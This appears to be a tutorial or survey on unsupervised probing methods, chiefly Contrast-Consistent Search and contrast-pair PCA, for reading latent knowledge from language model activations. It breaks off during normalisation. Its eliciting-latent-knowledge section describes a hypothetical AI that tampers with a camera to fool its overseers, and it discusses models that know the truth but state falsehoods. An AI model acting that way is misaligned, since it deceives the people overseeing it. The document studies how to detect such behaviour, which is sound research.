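# Unsupervised Methods for Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Model Activations

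## What it means to read a model's knowledge without labels

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and some of these appear to track whether a statement in the text is true, even when the model then outputs something false. Information that a model represents internally, whether or not its output states it, is called latent knowledge. Unsupervised methods try to find it in the numbers without labels, the marks of "true" and "false" that people usually attach to training examples. Much of the work descends from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), in which Burns, Ye and colleagues answered yes-no questions using only a model's internal numbers.

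### Activations, directions and probes

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. Given "New Orleans is in", the vector for "in" picks up information from the words before it. At the last layer, a good model uses that vector alone to give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Whatever matters for the next word has to reach the last token's vector, so that vector is a natural place to look for what the model knows.

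An activation is the vector at a given layer and token. Each layer adds its results to the activation it receives, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Choosing which layer to read is partly guesswork. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), the usual rule of thumb is to read the middle layers, which sit between those that process the input and those that produce the output. The alternative is to try every layer.

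An activation with $d$ entries is a point in $d$-dimensional space, where $d$ is typically in the thousands. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives a score, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, in three dimensions, the activation $(2, 1, -1)$ and the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ give $1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2$. If some direction represented truth, true statements would score higher along it than false ones.

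The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu, et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Simple linear tools recover many concepts, but there are well-documented concepts that models represent in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways.

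A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text, while the model itself stays fixed. The linear probe common in this work computes

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\theta$ a vector of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 2 with $b = 0$ becomes a probability of 0.88. In ordinary, supervised probing, researchers adjust $\theta$ and $b$ until the probabilities match known labels. Simplicity is an advantage here. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes random labels that a probe could only memorise. Linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels than on the real ones. For more flexible probes the gap was small, so their high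 accuracy may reflect the probe's own capacity to memorise. A linear probe trained with correct labels also gives unsupervised methods their yardstick, the supervised ceiling: the accuracy that labels would have achieved on the same activations.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it depends on the cut-off score above which a statement counts as true. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.45 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Accuracy on the same scores is 80% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 60% with a cut-off of 0.7. The difference between the two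 measures matters most when one class is much larger than the other. If 99 of 100 computer commands are harmless, labelling all of them harmless is 99% accurate but misses the one harmful command.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which dates back to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933, finds directions without any labels. If the activations are plotted as points and form a cigar-shaped cloud, the first principal component is the cigar's long axis, the direction along which the points vary most. It is the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\sum_i (v \cdot (h_i - \bar h))^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The calculation does not use truth labels, so if the texts differ mainly in length or topic, the first component will probably reflect length or topic. Even if a component separates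 true from false perfectly, PCA does not show which end is true, because $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the underlying problem with a story about a diamond. An AI system guards the diamond by operating a vault too complicated for its owners to run. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others might swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce videos that look just as good. To forecast a doctored video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering, but the people judging the video cannot see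 that information.

The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer and hope that its answers stay accurate on complicated ones. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that would both pass this training perfectly. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers when a plan is clever enough to fool the viewer, but they agree on every scene that people understand, so the training data doesn't determine which one the training will produce.

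Language models have a milder version of the same problem. Asking a model questions, the common approach, doesn't always reveal what it knows. People often write false things, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always the true one.

Burns and colleagues study a version of the problem narrow enough to test experimentally. The task is to answer a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" or "Is 22+59=237?", using only the model's activations on texts the researcher chooses, without labels or the model's own answers. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It looks for a direction in the activations that behaves this way, and they expect that few features other than truth do. CCS also assumes that a supervised probe would succeed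 on the same activations. This requires the model to be able to judge the statement and to actually judge it while processing the text, and they admit that it is unclear when both conditions hold.

The narrower version of the problem leaves out part of the original goal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that works in the worst case, against a system whose plans fool people. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on standard datasets whose answers people already knew, and on such datasets a direct translator and a human simulator would score about the same.

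### Should one do without labels?

A probe fitted to people's answers can also learn their mistakes. In the diamond story, if the people labelling the videos get even one wrong, the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator does, because the simulator reproduces the error.

Besides containing mistakes, labels are unreliable for some questions, and a model's knowledge would be most useful on those. Labels also describe the world, whereas the aim is to describe the model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, who tried to build a deception detector on CCS and came away pessimistic, warn that researchers easily confuse what they know, what they think the model knows and what it does know. If a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, the label "false" on "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is correct about geography but wrong about what the model holds.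 Researchers can use only facts so well settled that the model surely has them right, but Herrmann and Levinstein object that many other properties coincide with truth on such data, including "true and easy to verify online" and "true and believed by most Westerners", so labels cannot separate truth from them.

In many ordinary cases, there seems to be little reason to avoid labels. Farquhar and colleagues concede that outside the worst case, supervision is probably feasible and a good place to start. It can also require very few labels and no training. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) derives a "correctness direction" from fifty labelled examples by simple averaging, and this comes within 2.1 percentage points of a probe trained on fifty examples. That result compares two ways of using a small set of labels. It does not establish that fifty labels on easy questions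 carry over to hard ones.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested that step directly. They trained a probe on an easy labelled dataset of number comparisons and used it to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. On the larger of two Llama models, with 70 billion parameters, it reached an AUROC of 0.87. No other method they tried passed 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples from the task itself were harmless. On the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, the same method reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach with balanced data. Across all their hard datasets, neither training on easy labels nor training without labels proved reliable. They also raise perhaps the most awkward objection to unsupervised methods, which is that nobody can check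 the answers where no labels exist, so a failure can go unnoticed until it does damage.

In practice, "without labels" is a matter of degree. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) is unusually open about where labels come back in. Its method starts from pairs of statements, one with the correct completion and one without, so whoever writes them must know which completion is correct. Yes-no questions avoid this, since anyone can write "Yes" and "No" after "Is 22+59=237?" without doing the sum. But somebody must still decide which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two accuracies, and Canavan and colleagues chose the orientation with the higher AUROC. Canavan and colleagues also picked the layer where CCS had worked best on a dataset with known answers. The direction itself is still fitted without labels. Using a few trusted labels to choose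 its orientation seems a small concession, as long as it is disclosed.

### Decodable, used, believed

Going from "a probe can extract truth from the activations" to "the model knows this and is not telling" requires three separate claims. They are easy to overlook, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information can be decoded, meaning that a probe on the activations can predict which statements are true better than chance. High accuracy on new examples supports only this claim. *What do your logits know?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that is available in an activation from information that has a causal role. Much of the literature draws this distinction less carefully. For instance, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite probes that predict the truth of a claim even when the text misleads, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, their paper, treats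 these as a sign that models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. Such probes alone show only that the information can be decoded.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information when it computes its output. Testing this requires intervening on the model's activations. Belinkov reviews two such experiments with different results. Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations, and found that removing a property a probe could easily read did not always do much harm to word prediction. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a model's activations, which improved its performance on sentences that test agreement. So models use some decodable information but not all of it. To test a truth direction in the same way, one can ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true,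 push its activation towards the "false" end of the direction, and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues caution that a push along one direction can alter several features at once, so even a positive result needs careful interpretation.

The strongest claim is that the information is the model's own belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree:

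- accuracy on questions where the model should be right;
- coherence, so that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts and a paraphrase gets the same one;
- uniformity across subjects, so that one way of reading the activations works for cities and for arithmetic;
- use in producing the output.

A representation could largely meet these conditions and still encode someone else's beliefs. A model that continues a letter by a flat-earther has to represent what the flat-earther believes to choose the next words. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the knowledge of many simulated characters in much the same way as their own. They looked for a property that would single out the model's own knowledge and did not find one.

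### The procedure

1. Choose yes-no questions and write out each one twice, once with each answer. The two texts form a contrast pair.
2. Run both texts through the model and record an activation for each, usually at the last token of a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and the average "no" activation from every "no", to remove the effect of the answer word itself.
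4. Fit a direction without labels, for example by logical consistency or by PCA.
5. Score new questions along the direction, decide which end means "true", and turn the scores into answers.
6. Test whether the direction tracks knowledge or some other feature of the texts.

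## From word vectors to activations in context

The core of this procedure is to subtract within pairs and look for a direction that the differences share. This idea is older than CCS and comes from research on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute these vectors from how words occur together in a large body of text, and words with similar meanings end up close together. The embeddings are static, so a word has the same vector wherever it appears. In a language model the vector changes with the surrounding text, so researchers had to adapt the method, and only some of the results carried over.

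### The gender direction

Differences between static vectors often represent relationships. "Man" minus "woman", for instance, is roughly equal to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used this regularity to look for gender in a word2vec embedding of Google News, which has 300 numbers per word. One pair of words is a noisy guide, because words have several uses. "Man" can be a verb, and people grandfather a regulation but never grandmother one. They therefore combined ten pairs, including she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two vectors of pair $i$ and $d_i = a_i - b_i$, the steps are:

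1. Subtract the pair's midpoint from both vectors, which leaves $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$.
2. Run PCA on the resulting twenty vectors and keep the first component, $g$.
3. Divide $\sum_i (g \cdot d_i)^2$ by $\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2$ to get the share of variance that $g$ explains.

Suppose three pairs in two dimensions have differences $(3, 1)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(4, 0)$. The squares add up to 34 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so $g$ is the first axis and explains 94% of the variance. Subtracting the average difference, $(3.33, 0)$, from all three would change the sums to 0.67 and 2. PCA would then pick the second axis, which is noise, because the subtraction has removed what the pairs have in common.

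PCA requires only pairs of words that differ in gender. It works without labels for which word is female, since swapping the two words in a pair gives the same two points. This is also why the method suits yes-no questions whose answers are unknown.

On the real embedding, one component explained most of the variance in the ten differences. Ten random vectors in 300 dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so no component would explain much more than a tenth, and Bolukbasi and colleagues confirmed that the shares decline far more gradually for random vectors. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but ten hand-picked pairs are a small sample, and their plot of words along the she-he axis also shows only selected words. In a broader test, they asked crowd workers for a hundred words that are gendered by definition and checked whether each word's vector was closer to "she" or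 to "he". This gave the right gender for 92% of the words, while the same test with "Mary" and "John" gave it for only 75%. Occupations also fell in much the same order along the she-he axis in word2vec and in a GloVe embedding of web pages, with a rank correlation of 0.81. However, these checks use single pairs, so they support the idea of a gender direction more than the particular component that PCA found.

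Bolukbasi and colleagues then removed the direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". They replaced each vector $w$ with $w - (w \cdot g)g$ and rescaled it to length one, so every neutral word scored zero along $g$. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, judged by the original embedding, and used a standard algorithm to sort the altered vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 such words, and it predicted the leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

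The explanation is that removing one of 300 dimensions barely changes the distances between words, so "nurse" stays near "receptionist" and "caregiver" even though none of them scores as female any more. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it. Something similar could happen with truth. If a researcher erases a truth direction and the model's answers don't change, the model may never have used that information, or it may have recovered it from the remaining dimensions.

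### Why a word no longer has one vector

Attention makes a word's activation depend on its context. A Stanford AI Lab post illustrates how strong that dependence might be with the word "mouse". A model might have one vector for the rodent and another for the computer device, or a different vector for every sentence containing the word.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, investigated this in three early models: ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The main tool was cosine similarity,

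$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Ethayarajh averaged the similarity between a word's activations in different sentences, then subtracted the average for randomly chosen words. The result fell from lower to higher layers in all three models, so the activations became more specific to their sentence. "The", "of" and "to" were among the words that varied most, although they hardly have multiple senses, which counts against the idea of one vector per sense. On average, a word's first principal component explained less than 5% of the variance in its activations, after a similar adjustment.

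Some of these measurements are fragile. The similarity between random words was surprisingly high, and in GPT-2's last layer almost any two words had a cosine close to 1. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced this to a few "rogue" dimensions. In one layer of another model, XLNet, a single entry out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In XLNet's final layer that entry averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero. For example, the vectors $(180, 1)$ and $(180, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.9999, but without the first entry they point in opposite directions.

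Rogue dimensions also determined which words looked similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new similarities explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones. After the same operation on word2vec, they explained 99.8%. Timkey and van Schijndel also replicated Ethayarajh's analyses and found the results extremely sensitive to these dimensions. But the dimensions with the most influence on similarity were not necessarily the most important to the model. Ranking dimensions by how much the model's predictions changed when each was set to zero gave a quite different order. The rogue dimensions were strongly correlated with a token's position and with punctuation.

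Subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation corrects this, because every dimension then varies by the same amount. After this step, similarities agreed better with human judgements of word meaning, and the later layers no longer seemed to lose quality. PCA needs the same care, because an entry that varies a lot with position can dominate the first component if the two texts differ in length. A large constant entry is harmless, since it cancels when one text's activation is subtracted from the other's.

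### Averaging over sentences

The most direct way to apply word-vector methods to contextual activations is to turn the activations back into static vectors. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) averaged a word's activations across sentences containing it. If the model had split the word into several tokens, they first averaged the activations of those tokens within each sentence. This worked much better than giving the model the word by itself, probably because lone words are rare in training data.

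The averages were good word vectors. On a standard test that compares similarities between words with human ratings, vectors from the larger version of BERT reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for word2vec. The best layer depended on the amount of text. On a second test, the first layer did best with 100,000 sentences in total, but the fifteenth did best with a million. Activations in later layers vary more from sentence to sentence, so averaging the variation away takes more sentences. Even if a static vector captures only Ethayarajh's 5% of the variation in a word's activations, it can still represent the word's general meaning well.

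The gender results carried over less clearly to the averaged vectors. When Bommasani and colleagues ran the PCA recipe on them, the first component explained less than 35% of the variance in the pair differences for most models. They also compared several published measures of gender bias layer by layer in BERT. One peaked at the second-to-last layer, another was high at both ends and low in the middle, and a third hardly changed. Because the measures differ this much on the same vectors, a result from any one of them is weak evidence about gender in the model as a whole. Bommasani and colleagues also leave open whether the averages reliably represent the original model.

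*Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) applied the recipe to ELMo and found that words had a smaller component along the gender direction than in static embeddings. This result is similarly hard to interpret, because ELMo may associate these words less with gender, or a single direction may capture less of the association.

### Sentence templates

Researchers can write their own sentences for a word instead of averaging over the sentences it happens to occur in. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put words into templates such as "This is ___" and "___ is here", chosen because they add little meaning of their own. They tested, for example, whether sentences with male names were closer to sentences about careers, and those with female names to sentences about family. They measured closeness by cosine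 similarity and computed a p-value, the chance that randomly regrouping the names would produce a stronger association.

The results were inconsistent. Associating men with mathematics and women with art is much the same stereotype as associating men with science and women with art, so a sound test should give similar results for both. For BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. For GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, the pattern was reversed, with 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. May and colleagues suggested that the templates might be less neutral than they look, or that cosine similarity might be unsuitable for these models.

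Both have since gained support. The rogue dimensions are a concrete reason to distrust raw cosine similarities. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared nine supposedly neutral templates. Their bias scores should have been similar, but some of the correlations between them were very weak and some were negative. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) likewise reports erratic results when the templates include more context. Bommasani and colleagues object that such sentences are unlike anything in the models' training data. A sentence like "This is Katie" may not be neutral to a model, even if it seems so to a person.

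Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, went the other way and used as much variety as they could find. They took natural sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and video reviews, and swapped the gendered words, turning "his fans walked out" into "her fans walked out". PCA on the activations gave a gender subspace, meaning the space spanned by the first few components, which they then removed from BERT's sentence vectors. To measure the remaining bias they used the test of May and colleagues:

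| Treatment of BERT's sentence vectors | Average size of the bias effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0.354 |
| Gender removed from each word, then averaged | 0.861 |
| Subspace from simple templates | 0.298 |
| Subspace from varied natural sentences | 0.256 |

Applying the word-level method unchanged more than doubled the measured bias. Varied sentences did better than simple templates, and in further experiments the results generally improved and became steadier as Liang and colleagues added more sentences or more kinds of text. Still, the gap between 0.298 and 0.256 is small for such an erratic test. The average also obscures a failure in one of the six effects, which grew from 0.108 to 0.437 in size and changed direction.

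The formula as printed also has a problem, because it subtracts the average of all male sentences from each male sentence and the average of all female sentences from each female one. Taken literally, this removes the shared gender difference before PCA starts, as in the three-pair example above. Anyone reusing the method for gender should subtract each pair's midpoint instead. The procedure above for truth subtracts the two averages deliberately, because the shared difference there is only the word "yes" or "no".

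### Comparing whole statements

The third approach keeps the context and compares two complete sentences. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, sampled 400 sentences containing a gendered word, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and compared ELMo's vectors for an occupation word that appeared in both versions. For example, one can change "she" to "he" in "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake" and subtract the two vectors for "secretary". With a static embedding the difference would be zero because the word is the same, so any difference between ELMo's vectors must come from the rest of the sentence.

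PCA on these differences gave two strong components, whereas the static embedding had one. The first appeared to separate male from female contexts. The second grouped occupations by stereotype, with "lawyer" and "developer" on one side and "cashier" and "nurse" on the other. This interpretation is tentative because it relies on a plot of a few selected sentences. But a contextual model would plausibly represent the gender of the person in the sentence separately from the gender usually associated with the job. Statements about facts could have the same structure, with one direction for what the text asserts and another for what is generally true. A method that keeps only the first component might then find either direction.

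Zhao and colleagues also trained a supervised classifier to predict a person's gender from the vector of the occupation word. It was right for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, just as it can hide a difference between a classifier's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones.

### The moral direction

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) adapted the method from gender to moral judgement. They used a version of BERT that produces one vector for a whole sentence. Right and wrong actions don't form natural pairs like "he" and "she", so they instead chose verbs that earlier work had rated as positive, neutral or negative. They put these verbs into questions such as "Should I lie?", averaged the vectors over several wordings and ran PCA on the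 results. They used the first component as the "moral direction" and projected new phrases onto it to get a moral score.

To test it, they asked 29 students and 234 crowd workers yes-no questions about 117 actions. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the crowd's. Some examples, all on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Action | Model | Students | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
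| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The first two rows show what context adds, since a static vector for "killing" would be the same in both. The last two show that individual scores can be far off even when the overall correlation is high.

Schramowski and colleagues say the first component explains the majority of the variance, but it explains only 25.64%. A direction can still be useful if it explains little variance, but the choice of verbs is a more serious issue. With randomly chosen verbs, the first component explained 14.73%, and its scores correlated at best moderately with people's answers. So morality was the most prominent feature of the activations because the researchers had chosen verbs at the moral extremes.

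"Love" and "help" are also more pleasant words than "steal" and "lie", so the component could be tracking pleasantness. The correlation with people's answers doesn't rule this out, because most of the actions people approve of are also pleasant to read about. A harder test used 966 pairs of similar sentences, such as one about shooting at a paper target and one about shooting at a person, and the direction identified the more acceptable sentence 84% of the time. Broad differences of topic can't explain this result, but pleasantness could still, since shooting a person is also less pleasant than shooting a target. A convincing test would need unpleasant but right actions, such as amputating a limb to save a life, and pleasant but wrong ones.

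### When a static vector is enough

A static vector is enough for questions about a word in general, such as whether "nurse" has female associations across a body of text. It is also enough at layers where the model has not yet added context. ELMo's first layer, for instance, is a look-up table with one vector per word. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) found a strong gender direction in this layer using only "he" and "she", and removing that direction from it made the model's later inferences more neutral.

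Truth is a property of statements rather than individual words. "Paris is in France" and "France is in Paris" contain the same words, so their static word vectors have the same average, but only the first statement is true. Averaging a word's activations over many sentences has a similar flaw because it mixes true sentences with false ones. The part of the older work that is usable for latent knowledge is therefore the comparison of whole statements.

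To test whether a direction transfers from one setting to another, it is better to compare scores than to take the cosine between the old and new directions. The cosine is undefined between word2vec and BERT, whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions, and within one model a rogue dimension can dominate it. To compare scores, one fits the direction on some words and sentence forms, scores the same new items in both settings, and checks whether the rankings agree with each other and with known answers. The new items should include sentence forms not used in the fitting, given how badly the "neutral" templates agreed. A random direction and a direction fitted on randomly chosen examples, like the random verbs in the moral study, are useful baselines. Repeating the test on standardised activations shows whether a few large dimensions are responsible for the result. Showing that the model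 uses the direction also requires an intervention.

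## Building contrast pairs and preparing the activations

The simplest contrast pair is a yes-or-no question answered both ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the answers is true, so the activations should differ in whatever way the model represents truth. They will also differ because one text contains "Yes" and the other "No", and that difference is usually much larger. Most of the preparation consists of removing the difference due to the words "Yes" and "No" while keeping the difference due to truth.

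A contrast pair can use any two answers that exclude each other. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues wrote 'Is the sentiment of "I loved this movie." positive or negative?' and ended one text with "positive" and the other with "negative". AG News, a set of news paragraphs, has four topics, so they offered the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one as choice 1 and choice 2, and ended the texts with "choice 1" and "choice 2". They randomized the order of the topics so that neither choice would be right more often. But somebody has to know the correct topic to include it, so building these pairs requires labels before any fitting starts. Asking "Is this paragraph about sport?" would avoid that, but with four equally common topics the answer would be "No" three times out of four, and unbalanced answers cause other problems, as shown below.

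Longer outputs can also form contrast pairs. Canavan and colleagues present a proposed solution to a maths problem as a claim, add "I think this claim is", and end one version with a positive word and the other with a negative word.

### Answers or negations

One can also negate the sentence itself. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, pair "Grass is green." with "Grass is not green." A third form adds a verdict to a statement. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No."

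Answer pairs are easier to control than negated pairs. In a model that processes text from left to right, the two texts of an answer pair produce identical activations up to the answer, so they differ only from the answer onward. The texts of a negated pair diverge at "not", and the model has to carry the effect of that word through the rest of the sentence. If it handles negation badly, the pair may fail even though the model encodes the fact. Negations are also easy to write incorrectly. The opposite of "All birds can fly" is "Not all birds can fly", while "All birds cannot fly" could mean that no bird can. However, negated pairs work for plain statements, and both sentences can end with the same full stop.

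### What a good pair isolates

Ideally, the two texts differ only in the feature of interest. Schouten and Bloem add that this is impossible to achieve perfectly, and that the model might represent even perfect pairs imperfectly. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the texts share, such as the topic of the question. A difference that is the same in every pair, such as "Yes" against "No", can be removed by subtracting its average. Unwanted differences that vary from pair to pair are more dangerous, because neither step reliably removes them.

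Contrast pairs are especially likely to differ in ways other than truth when the answers are whole sentences. In PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical tasks, each answer is a complete solution, and one may be longer or more detailed than the other. The difference is subtler in film reviews. A review containing "loved" matches the tone of "positive" and clashes with "negative", so a direction that tracks whether the tones clash could separate the answers as well as a direction that tracks truth.

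The basic check is to read a random sample of pairs and look for any difference besides truth. After fitting, it also helps to sort the pairs by score and read those at the two extremes. This is how Schouten and Bloem discovered that a direction fitted on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, was tracking sentiment. Even so, a model may pick up on differences that people don't notice when reading.

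### Wording the prompts

A prompt here is a template with slots for the question and the answer. Burns and colleagues report using 8 to 13 prompts per dataset, nine on average, although their own list has only five for the QNLI dataset. Most came from an existing public collection. Using several wordings makes the results depend less on the quirks of any one, and it provides more texts from the same questions.

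Using varied templates also adds variation unrelated to truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found that mixing very different templates badly hurt the performance of both CCS and contrast-pair PCA. Placing the varied text in a standard frame that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" recovered most of the lost performance. A sensible default is therefore to use several wordings that all end with the same question.

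The separator between question and answer depends on the model. Burns and colleagues used a space for T5, a line break for GPT-J and a special token for DeBERTa. Printing a few tokenised texts can confirm that the last token is the intended one, since an answer can span several tokens and a stray space or line break can change which token comes last.

### Which token to read

Researchers usually use the activation at the last token, which is the answer token if the text ends with the answer. By then the model has processed the answer and can relate it to the question, but the activation also represents the answer word very strongly. If a full stop follows the answer, researchers can use the activation there instead. The full stop is the same token in both texts, so any difference between its two activations must come from earlier words. Schouten and Bloem tried both positions on nine datasets,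 and neither was consistently better for CCS.

The answer doesn't have to be near the end of the input. Burns and colleagues tested this on Amazon product reviews with the prompt "The following movie review expresses a [label] sentiment:", followed by the review. They replaced "[label]" with "positive" or "negative" and still read the last token, which was now part of the review. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, almost the same as with ordinary prompts. The test used one dataset and one model, DeBERTa, which processes text in both directions.

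Mallen and colleagues raise the more general concern that the answer tokens in contrast pairs put their models in an unfamiliar situation. They had trained the models to produce answers, not to continue reading after one. Their probes worked anyway, but any method that needs contrast pairs makes the model read an answer it may never have given.

### Encoder or decoder

Some models, including T5 and UnifiedQA, have two stacks of layers: an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. To get activations from the decoder, Burns and colleagues gave the question to the encoder and the candidate answer to the decoder. To get them from the encoder, they gave it both the question and the answer and left the decoder's input empty. Without the answer, the encoder would process the same text for both versions of a contrast pair, and every difference between their activations would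 be zero.

They chose whichever stack generally gave the lower CCS loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. This choice needs no labels because the loss, which CCS minimises during fitting, is computed without them. UnifiedQA's encoder was also harder to mislead in one test. When they put a list of absurdly wrong answers to other questions before the prompt, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with the decoder but did not fall with the encoder. This may be because the decoder is closer to the output. Models such as Llama have only a decoder, so the only choice is the layer.

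### Which layer to read

Burns and colleagues mostly used activations from the last layer, for simplicity. When they tried every second layer, the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA gave better results than those at the end. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also found that the accuracy of CCS varied significantly by layer, and reported accuracy at the best layer for each benchmark. Identifying the best layer requires labels, so these results are a generous estimate of what CCS could achieve without them. Even so, CCS got only 53% on Alpaca, one of the three benchmarks.

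Mallen and colleagues propose a rule, the earliest informative layer. They had trained models to give wrong answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correct ones when "Alice" did. Probes on early layers found little signal of any kind. Probes on late layers sometimes followed the model's output, so that in Bob's prompts they reproduced his errors. The best layer should therefore be late enough to contain the information and no later. The rule takes the first layer $l$ for which

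$$\mathrm{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5),$$

where $\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max}$ is the best result of any layer. Suppose layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 score 0.70, 0.885, 0.90 and 0.89. The best is 0.90, so the threshold is $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.88$, and the rule selects layer 12 although layer 16 scores slightly higher. If no layer beats guessing, the rule falls back on the middle one.

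Computing these scores requires a labelled validation set, which can consist of easy questions like those used for fitting. The rule matters more for supervised probes than for CCS and contrast-pair PCA, which rarely followed the model's output at any layer in the same experiments. For these two methods, a poor choice of layer mostly reduces accuracy. Fitting a probe at every layer takes little enough compute to be routine, and *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for these methods, does it automatically.

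### Subtracting the answer word

Let $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ be the activations for the Yes text and the No text of question $i$, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ the averages of all the Yes activations and all the No activations. Normalisation replaces them with

$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-.$$

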